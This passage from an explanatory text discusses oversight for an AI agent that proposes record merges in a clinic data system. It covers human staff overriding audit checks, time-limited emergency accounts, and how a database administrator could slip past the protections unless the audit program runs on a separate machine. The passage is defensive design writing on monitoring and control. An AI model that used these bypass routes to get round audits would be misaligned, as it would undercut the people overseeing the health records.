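The objection is stronger against the agent than against automation in general. In this design, fixed programs do nearly all the nightly work, and the agent only proposes merges and writes new programs when a clinic changes its files. If the clinics rarely change their files and simple rules find most duplicates, the managers could leave the agent out and lose little. An agent is worth the extra checks when the incoming data are messy and change often.

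### Will staff bypass it?

Some engineers will override the checks, especially if the checks often stop good runs. If the audit program does this every week, the engineer will learn to override it, and she may do so when it has found a real error. Zhang recommends measuring a check's errors in both directions, so the auditor should record false alarms as well as missed errors. To keep approvals from becoming a formality, Eshun and colleagues suggest having people take turns reviewing a sample of automatically approved actions.

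Staff also need a legitimate way to act quickly. If a doctor reports a dangerous error at 16:00, the engineer shouldn't have to wait for the nightly run. M. Holm could open an emergency account that expires after an hour, records every change and alerts the health office when it opens. The auditor reviews each use the next day. If staff open the account every week, the normal procedure is too slow for something they regularly need to do, and the managers should speed it up.

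An administrator who controls the database can still get around all of this. The protection in *Beyond Approved Actions* works only if administrators don't change the permissions or the database's own functions while it runs. The nightly comparison of the register with the log would expose a direct edit by the next morning, but only if the administrator can't also change the audit program, so that program should run on a machine that belongs to the health office.
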